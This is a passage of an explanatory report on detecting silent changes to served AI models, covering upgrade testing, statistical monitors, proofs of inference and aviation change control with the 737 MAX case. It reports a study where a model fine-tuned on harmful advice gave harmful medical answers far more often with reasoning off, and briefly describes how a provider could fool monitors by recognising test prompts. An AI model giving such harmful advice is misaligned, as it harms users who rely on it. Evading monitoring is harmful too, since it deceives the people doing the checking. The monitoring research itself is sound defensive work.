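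| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

A Qwen model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked normal with reasoning on, but its score dropped 30 points with reasoning off, even though the weights were the same. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions, since its written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Another possibility is that reasoning gives its original safety training a chance to take effect.

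This matters for served models because providers adjust how long they reason by default. A modest cut may do little harm, since in a separate experiment 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift at the 75% dose. Switching reasoning off is riskier, and Kaplan recommends testing a model with reasoning on and off. The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, so it doesn't show that any provider's update has caused such a shift, or that a much larger model would behave the same way.

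### How builders test an upgrade

A company that builds on a served model can't rely on published studies to cover its own product. A bank, for example, needs to know whether the new version still explains overdraft fees correctly. Companies usually protect themselves by running a fixed set of test cases on both the old and new versions before switching.

Ma and colleagues argue that teams using language models can't treat a single failed test as a bug, as ordinary software teams do, because about one answer in ten may go wrong in any update while others improve. They recommend grouping test cases by subject and setting a minimum score for each group. A bank might have separate groups for fees, fraud reports and complaints. If a new model improves on complaints but gets worse on fraud, the group scores will show it even when the overall average doesn't. The team also recommends recording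 which prompt goes with which model version, since an upgrade may require a new prompt.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure for testing a new model version before upgrading to it. The company using the model first writes measurable requirements for what it must do. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each test several times. Finally, it compares each group's score with the requirements, and if any group falls short, it blocks the upgrade until somebody has reviewed it. For a programming assistant, the paper suggests requiring that more than 95% of the database code passes its tests, that all structured data has the right format, and that there are no security violations.

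One study tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface. Code for databases and logins stayed reliable from model to model, but tasks with strict formatting requirements often failed. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

The trial is too small to show how often upgrades cause such problems. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the team attributed to a silent change on Anthropic's servers. With so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as likely an explanation. The web interface also adds a system prompt that Anthropic updates, so it is a poor place to test what an API customer would get.

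Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and good thresholds are hard to choose. Suppose a gate requires more than 95 passes in 100 tests. A good model with a long-run pass rate of 97% would fail the gate about 18% of the time by chance, while a worse model with a pass rate of 92% would get through about 9% of the time. More tests would reduce both errors, but every test costs money, and somebody has to write and maintain it.

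These precautions matter most in regulated industries. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats instability after a change as a separate risk, alongside factual errors and privacy breaches. Zhou's case study is an assistant inside software for clinical research. If such an assistant passed its checks in January and the provider changed the model in March, the January results may no longer describe the product staff are using, even though the software company hasn't changed its own code.

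A pre-release test can only block an upgrade that the company controls. A company using a snapshot can stay on the old version while it fixes its prompts, but only until the retirement date. If it uses an alias, the new model is already answering customers by the time a test fails. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, therefore recommend running the tests continuously as well as before each release. They work for Thoughtworks, a consultancy with an interest in selling this kind of work, but the advice is sound for anyone whose model can change without notice. A failed test on an alias only shows that something is wrong, so the company also needs a second model that it has already tested in order to switch quickly.

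## How can outsiders detect a silent change, and what have they found?

A company's own test cases show whether its product still works, but running them all day to detect a changed model is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five served models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since developed much cheaper tests, some of which use only one token of output.

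Even an unchanged model's answers vary, so these tests all check whether two sets of answers differ by more than usual. Suppose a tester collects one set on Monday and another on Friday, using the same prompts and settings. Monday's answers come from a probability distribution P, which gives the chance of each possible answer, and Friday's come from a distribution Q. The tester assumes that P and Q are the same, then calculates the p-value, which is how often an unchanged model would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is below a threshold such as 5%, the tester rejects the assumption and reports a change.

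With a 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons of an unchanged model will raise a false alarm. A test can also miss real changes, and the share it catches is its statistical power. Collecting more answers raises the power but also the cost, so much of the research is about getting more information from fewer tokens.

If a model has downloadable weights, the tester can run a trusted copy and compare against its answers instead of answers collected earlier from the service. The same calculation then shows whether a hosting company is serving the model it advertises.

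### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares passages of text. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, collected about ten continuations of each snippet from both sides, and counted the positions at which each pair of continuations had the same token. If a model hasn't changed, an old continuation should match a new one about as well as it matches another old one. The test therefore computes a distance:

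D = (average old–old match) + (average new–new match) − 2 × (average old–new match)

If continuations from the same date match in 12 positions on average, but those from different dates match in only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For an unchanged model, D would be close to 0.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the team had quantised or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text.) The test was much weaker against the mildest change, storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. After the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (gave it a short round of extra training) on 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though it used only continuations of Wikipedia.

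### One letter in, one token out

A tester who sees only a model's answers needs many of them to detect a small change in its probabilities. If the model's chance of starting its answer with "Yes" falls from 60% to 55%, the tester needs about 1,500 answers from each date to have a good chance of noticing. Some APIs also return log probabilities (logprobs) for the most likely tokens, which show the shift almost directly. Chauvin and colleagues used these to build a detection method called logprob tracking.

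The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the top candidates for that token, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers wobble from one request to the next, so the tester repeats the request and averages each token's logprob. The test statistic S is the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |old averageᵢ − new averageᵢ|

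Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared in either set. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the method uses the lowest logprob on that list, since the missing value can't be higher.

Take an invented case with two tokens and three requests on each date:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's logprobs | −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 | −1.19, −1.20, −1.21 |
| Monday's average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
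| Friday's logprobs | −0.61, −0.62, −0.63 | −1.04, −1.05, −1.06 |
| Friday's average | −0.62 | −1.05 |

The averages moved by 0.12 and 0.15, so S = (0.12 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.135. In ordinary probabilities, token A fell from about 61% to 54% and token B rose from 30% to 35%.

To find out whether 0.135 is large, the tester uses a permutation test. If nothing changed between Monday and Friday, shuffling the dates among the answers should produce values of S about as large as the real one. The tester pools all six answers, splits them at random into two new groups of three, and calculates S again. For example, swapping Monday's third answer with Friday's first gives an S of only 0.045.

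There are 20 ways to split six answers into two groups of three. Only two give an S as large as 0.135: the real split and the one that swaps Monday's answers with Friday's. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is too high to report a change even though the two dates look completely different. With ten answers from each date, there are 184,756 possible splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. In practice, the software tries a random selection of splits instead of all of them.

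Fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, so they slightly shift its answers to nearly every prompt. Its response to the letter "x" could therefore reveal that somebody has retrained it on, say, legal questions.

Chauvin and colleagues tested logprob tracking on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They had fine-tuned some, added random noise to others, and deleted some of the weights in the rest. They compared it with Gao and colleagues' test and with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They measured each method's accuracy as the probability that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

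| Method | What it sends each time | Accuracy | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the price of GPT-4.1. The accuracy figures for logprob tracking and the quiz are so close that their order could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is clear. Logprob tracking also detected much smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the quiz required the deletion of a sixteenth and model equality testing required half.

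All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA changed the test model hundreds to thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps.

The main weakness of logprob tracking is that most providers don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for served models, only 23% of working endpoints did. Providers can also restrict access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them.

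### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

When two tokens are tied for the highest score at a low temperature, a tiny change to the model's weights can turn an even mixture of two answers into the same answer almost every time. If one token leads another by 0.01 in score, the two are almost equally likely at a temperature of 1, at about 50.2% and 49.8%, but at a temperature of 0.001 the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second. Ordinary prompts rarely reveal a small change at low temperatures because the same token wins before and after it.

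The team proved a general version of this. When a prompt has a single most likely next token, the ratio of a small change's signal to the noise from random sampling falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero. When tokens tie for most likely, the ratio instead grows without limit for almost any direction of change in the weights.

Exact ties occur in practice, though in theory they almost never should, because computers round the scores and because small differences between servers can change which token scores highest in a near-tie. To find them, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts will reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time. On most of the commercial endpoints in the study, this search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

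The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record which tokens appear. Later, the tester sends it three more times and reports a change if a token shows up in one set of answers but not in the other. If k tokens tie, with n₁ reference answers and n₂ later checks, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and 3 checks, the probability of a false alarm is 2 × (1/2)^50 + 2 × (1/2)^3, or about 0.25. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which is the probability that all three checks of an unchanged model give the same token.

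The chance of missing a change is at most p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂, where p₁ is the share of the old tokens that the new model still produces and p₂ is the share of the new tokens that the old model also produced. If the new model produces only one of the two tied tokens, p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1. The test could then miss the change only if the other token appeared in none of the 50 reference answers, which has a probability of at most (1/2)^50, or about one in a quadrillion.

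That tiny figure applies only if the change breaks the tie completely. If the change only shifted the probabilities to 90% and 10%, three checks would still show both tokens about 27% of the time, and in those cases the test would miss the change.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because someone who checked one border input every day would get one about every four days. Using several prompts solves this if the tester reports a change only when more than one looks odd. If five prompts behave independently, the chance that all five seem to collapse on the same day is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. Several prompts also help because a change may break some ties and leave others almost intact.

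Chauvin and colleagues averaged a distance over five prompts. For each prompt, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If two tokens go from a 50–50 tie to 100–0, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. On altered open models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

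This method may not work for much longer on the most advanced models. It needs a temperature at or near zero, which recent Claude models and GPT-6 Astra no longer accept. It also needs the first token the model produces, which in a reasoning model is part of the reasoning. On two Amazon endpoints that hid the reasoning, the search for border inputs failed altogether. Gao and colleagues' test avoids the temperature problem by using a temperature of 1, but it costs far more to run continuously.

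### What the monitors found

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year means one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
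| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, mostly on the servers of companies that host other developers' models. The other three affected closed models and were evidently the two at Azure and the one at xAI. At least one of Azure's changes affected GPT-4o, and xAI's affected Grok 4.

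A hosted open-weight model can behave differently over time even though its published weights do not change, because the host chooses the software, chips and numerical precision. Hosts that compete on price have good reason to keep adjusting these, so open-weight models may be less stable than customers expect.

An earlier study also found large differences between hosts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 failed. The failures were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed every test. One of Perplexity's versions of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

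Percy Liang, one of the audit's three authors, co-founded Together, a provider that passed. The paper discloses this and says the team showed no provider the results before publication. The audit compared each endpoint with the published weights but did not track it over time, so a failure could reflect a choice the host made at launch.

The border-input study by Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026. A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints changed by this rule, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.86 in the logprob study. The border-input study is more recent, but it covered different endpoints over a much shorter period, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change models more often.

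One of the eight changes had a known cause. On 29 January Together redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. It announced the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it. Two more changes affected a version of DeepSeek-V3 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for the same version to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so these hosts may have made a similar switch.

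*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects 800 very short answers every few hours and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the text. The monitor uses the same prompts for every model, so the tester doesn't have to search for new ones after each change, as is usually necessary with border inputs. In trials, it detected a new model version, a quantised copy and different serving software at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

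In November 2025, their monitor tracked the same version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, on several hosts. The model stayed stable on the servers of its developer, Moonshot, but nearly every check on DeepInfra triggered an alarm. Frequent alarms may not mean frequent updates, because a host that spreads requests over a varying mix of chips and software could trigger them without anyone changing anything.

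### Alarms without explanations

A test can show that an endpoint's answers have shifted without showing why. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 suspected changes was probably trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the code that converts numbers into text.

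In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues were able to learn what had triggered their monitor's alarm about the host Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, but nobody had updated the model. Such a move could still matter to a customer whose software depends on exact formatting.

A model's answers can also shift without getting worse. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two endpoints' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed. A detected shift is therefore a reason to run the more expensive tests that check whether the product still works.

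Researchers who monitor continuously also have to ignore small shifts. With 189 endpoints and a comparison every hour, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce more than 200 false alarms a day. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.135 in the worked example would have been too small to report. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but their field monitoring would probably have missed many changes of that size.

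Faults that affect only a few requests are even harder to detect. When Anthropic's router began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, a monitor that made one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of encountering the fault on a given day. Even then, one strange answer among 24 would hardly have changed the average. A monitor that checks only one token also misses changes that appear later in an answer, such as the model stopping sooner.

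None of these studies covered chat products, which change most often. For example, sending "x" to an API snapshot of GPT-4o in April 2025 would not have revealed the flattering version in ChatGPT.

### Do companies secretly alter their snapshots?

In the field results, OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. The other providers averaged about one change per endpoint-year. At that rate OpenAI would have had about seven, and if changes happen independently, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. The results therefore give little support to the belief that OpenAI silently changes its models, which many developers hold, usually after a model they rely on performs poorly for a while.

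This doesn't prove that OpenAI never alters a snapshot. Even if snapshots actually changed 0.4 times per endpoint-year, there would be about a 6% chance of a clean record like this one, and the strict threshold would have missed small changes. But if the company had regularly replaced its snapshots with noticeably cheaper models, the monitor would very probably have caught it.

For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to OpenAI's API 69,600 times over two months between March and May 2026. They recorded the system fingerprint that came with each answer, which is a code for the server set-up. OpenAI had once expected this code to change perhaps a few times a year. Each of the four dated snapshots in the study returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any snapshot's answers.

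The codes show that a fixed snapshot name covers a constantly shifting set of machines, but not that the weights changed. OpenAI may run the same weights on many slightly different server configurations, and the study didn't measure whether the answers differed from one code to another. New codes also appear too often for a developer to investigate each one, which makes the fingerprint useless for its original purpose. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

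There is hardly any evidence on whether Anthropic and Google change their models silently. Neither company ran any of the 189 endpoints in the logprob study. The border-input study monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only for 23 days. It monitored no Gemini models because the four Gemini endpoints it tried produced no border inputs, even after 15,000 requests each.

There is much stronger evidence that the same open-weight model can behave differently on different hosts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of hosts that declared different numerical precisions for the same model. Using only the text of the answers, its test perfectly distinguished the two versions of Qwen3-235B. It scored 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2, where 0.5 would be guessing. The hosts may have differed in other ways too, so precision might not explain all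 of the difference.

### Proving which model ran

A provider that wanted to deceive testers could recognise their prompts and answer those from the old model. A prompt like the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think providers would hesitate because getting caught doing this would damage their reputation more than an undisclosed update would. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The test ranks that answer against about 100 from a trusted local copy, and if the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Needing only one answer makes evasion harder, but outsiders still have to infer the model's identity from its behaviour.

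Alternatively, the provider can supply evidence with each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while choosing a token. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software packs the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer into a 258-byte proof, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes. The checker runs the same text through their own copy of the model and compares the largest activations, allowing for small differences. The method uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least.

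In experiments with three small open models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different chips. Checking is faster than generating because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check work by untrusted computers during a training project, reports that checking can be up to 100 times as fast. The project also saved time by checking only a random sample of the work. Contributors didn't know which work it would check, and they lost their reward if their work failed.

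TOPLOC suits open-weight models, since the checker needs a copy of the weights. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give an auditor a copy of theirs. TOPLOC also examines the activations before the software picks a token, so on its own it would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token. INTELLECT-2 added a separate check on how the software chose tokens.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require the provider to share its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. If OpenAI published such a code on the day it released a snapshot, customers could later verify that the weights hadn't changed.

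The difficulty is the computing time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system of this kind, on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Producing a proof took nearly six and a half minutes, though the proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. The same paper proposes a much faster method, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals those along one path through the network. Each step takes milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 1.7 megabytes. The method is faster because it replaces cryptographic guarantees with an assumption that different models produce distinguishable internal values.

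Other recent figures are hard to compare because the hardware and tasks differ. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of text took between 104 and 526 seconds for versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on ordinary processors. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, but its proofs concern how a company trained a model, not how it serves one. Proving time grew more slowly than model size, with a model 104 times as large taking only 8.3 times as long. But a two-minute proof is still too slow for customers who expect answers in seconds.

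Providers could also use secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and software that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis favour this when the provider is willing to cooperate, because any change to the configuration would alter the record. They note that it would take considerable engineering and a system for managing signing keys that doesn't yet exist for AI services.

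Checking only a sample of answers would reduce the computation needed for any of these proofs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes audits that add little to the computation needed to run a model and keep its weights private. It assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, since cheating less often would save little money. If each check reliably exposed a bad answer, 50 random checks would catch such a provider 99.5% of the time.

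## How does aviation control changes to a certified aircraft?

A US aircraft manufacturer needs approval for every change to a certified design, whereas an AI provider can replace a served model whenever it likes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, sets out the approval procedure in Part 21 of its regulations.

The procedure starts from the type design, an exact description of the aircraft. The eCFR, the US government's online version of its regulations, defines a type design as the drawings and specifications that establish the aircraft's configuration and features, along with information on its dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes. The type design also includes maintenance limits, such as how long certain parts may stay in use.

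The manufacturer sends the FAA the type design, along with test reports and calculations showing that the aircraft meets the safety standards. Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, notes that manufacturers can rely on analysis or inspection for some features but that testing remains central. An airliner with a new type of jet engine, for example, must complete at least 300 hours of operation in reliability tests. Once the manufacturer has shown that a test aircraft matches the type design, it needs the FAA's agreement to alter that aircraft before the FAA tests it. Otherwise the FAA might approve a design that differs from the aircraft it tested.

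If the aircraft passes, the FAA issues a type certificate, which covers the type design, the operating limits and the standards the aircraft met. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, so a manufacturer can keep building and modifying the same design for decades.

A type certificate approves a design, and each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, an aircraft qualifies only if it conforms to its type design and is in a condition to fly safely. A factory with an approved production system gets these certificates for its new aircraft without further proof, but the FAA may inspect any of the aircraft.

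### From a proposed change to an approval

A manufacturer that wants to change the design of an FAA-certified aircraft first has to classify the change as minor or major. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A new reading light on an airliner would probably be a minor change, but larger engines would certainly be a major one.

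A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has already accepted, before sending the FAA any data about it. For a major change, it has to submit a description and supporting data, show that the change and every area it affects meet the standards, and certify in writing that they do.

The manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if the FAA finds that a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft meets the rules. If the larger engines also needed a new wing and fuselage, for example, the FAA might require a new certificate.

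If the manufacturer can keep the old certificate, it must then work out which version of the safety standards applies, because the FAA has tightened many of them since the 1990s. In principle, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applies. An application for an airliner is valid for five years, so a project that takes longer may have to meet newer standards.

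Manufacturers can still use the old standards for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, and for changes that the FAA finds are not significant. For a significant change, they can use an older standard where the newer one would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

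These exceptions matter because manufacturers now modify old designs more often than they create new ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) gives this trend as the reason for rewriting the rules. An exception can be sensible, since replacing a safe, well-tested door mechanism just to satisfy a newer rule could introduce new faults. But after enough exceptions, a newly built aircraft may have systems that the FAA would not accept in a new design.

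The manufacturer proposes how to classify a change and which standards should apply, and the FAA decides whether the proposal is right. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) describes this process for applicants in eight steps. The manufacturer's own staff often do much of the approval work. US law lets the FAA delegate inspections, tests and findings of compliance to qualified people in private companies, and Boeing has a unit of employees who do this on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in a similar way because companies have specialists that regulators lack, but this means the specialists have to judge work that their employer wants approved.

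### Software and urgent fixes

The minor-or-major test applies to software as well as to metal parts. A manufacturer that rewrites the code controlling the tail has changed the type design, even if the aircraft looks the same.

The amount of checking depends on what could happen if the software failed. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes five levels of design assurance, one for each class of failure from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect". Software that could cause a crash needs the most rigorous development and testing, and software that doesn't affect safety needs very little. Engineers normally trace each aircraft-level requirement down to the requirements for specific software, so they can explain why the code is there and test whether it does its job.

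Approval before release cannot catch every fault, so the FAA also issues airworthiness directives for aircraft already in service. A directive is a legally binding order to inspect, repair or limit the use of a product. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists, or could develop, in other aircraft of the same design. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator that ignores a directive breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft.

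If the aircraft needs a design change, the manufacturer must submit one for approval when the FAA asks, then make the details available to every operator. An operator may propose a different fix but needs the FAA's approval to use it. Directives also apply to aircraft that their owners have modified, so an owner can't avoid one by arguing that the aircraft no longer matches the original.

### Hazard reviews inside the company

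Aviation companies must also do their own check for hazards before they change a system. The FAA requires airlines to have a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, and is extending the requirement to manufacturers. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put theirs into operation, according to the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*.

A company with such a system must review hazards whenever it introduces a new system or revises an existing one. It describes what the system is for, where it operates, who runs it and how it connects to other systems. It then identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides how to reduce the risk. Before putting a safeguard in place, it must judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable.

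For instance, an airline that wants to move its maintenance records to new software would have to consider whether mechanics could miss an overdue inspection during the switch. It might run both systems for a month. If it finds a hazard that another company could help control, it has to tell that company.

After a change, companies must still monitor their operations, investigate incidents and let employees report problems confidentially without fear of punishment. Manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. The FAA doesn't approve each hazard review in advance, so the quality of a review depends heavily on the company that does it.

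### The Boeing 737 MAX

The approval process did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Boeing applies to amend the 737's type certificate |
| 2016 | Boeing makes the MCAS flight-control software more powerful |
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the first MAX model |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes in Indonesia |
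| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive |
| January 2019 | The FAA begins its first detailed analysis of MCAS |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX |
| November 2020 | The FAA lets the MAX fly again |

The original 737 dates from 1967, and Boeing certified the MAX, the fourth generation, as a change to that design. After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. They reported in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the MAX had to meet some standards from 1967, some from the date of Boeing's application and others from the years between.

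The House Transportation Committee (2020) explains that the MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

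Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it to stop the nose rising too far at low speed. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The FAA did not examine MCAS in detail early on because Boeing had indicated that it would rarely activate. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that during flight tests in 2016, Boeing increased MCAS's power to push the nose down in some conditions but sent the FAA no documents about the change (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The inspector general criticized communication both between Boeing and the FAA and within the FAA (Insurance Journal,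 2020).

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and that nobody had properly rechecked the assumptions behind them. One assumption was that pilots would immediately correct the aircraft's trim, the setting that keeps it level without constant force on the controls. The crews on the two fatal flights faced a far more complicated situation than the assessments had anticipated, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

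Most pilots had little chance to learn about MCAS beforehand because Boeing had removed it from the draft operating manual. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. As a result, the FAA board that set the training requirements did not fully understand MCAS and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

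Delegation made these gaps harder to spot. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, citing the inspector general's charts, reports that the share of certification plans Boeing handled itself rose from about a third to nearly 90% in three years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider a high share unsafe in itself, as long as the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. The review also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA.

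Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned that a falsely high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could lead to repeated nose-down commands (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Airlines had to add instructions to their flight manuals for recognising and responding to the problem. The directive relied on pilots to handle the fault and left the software, MCAS, in service. Several FAA certification engineers first got a full picture of how MCAS worked when the agency analysed it in detail two months later.

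After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the main faults in MCAS. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, could reset and push the nose down again, and had too much authority over the trim. Together, these faults meant that one bad sensor could make MCAS keep pushing the nose down against the pilots' inputs.

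The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area, though some people had predicted that a simple software fix would soon return the aircraft to service. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of the repaired system, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

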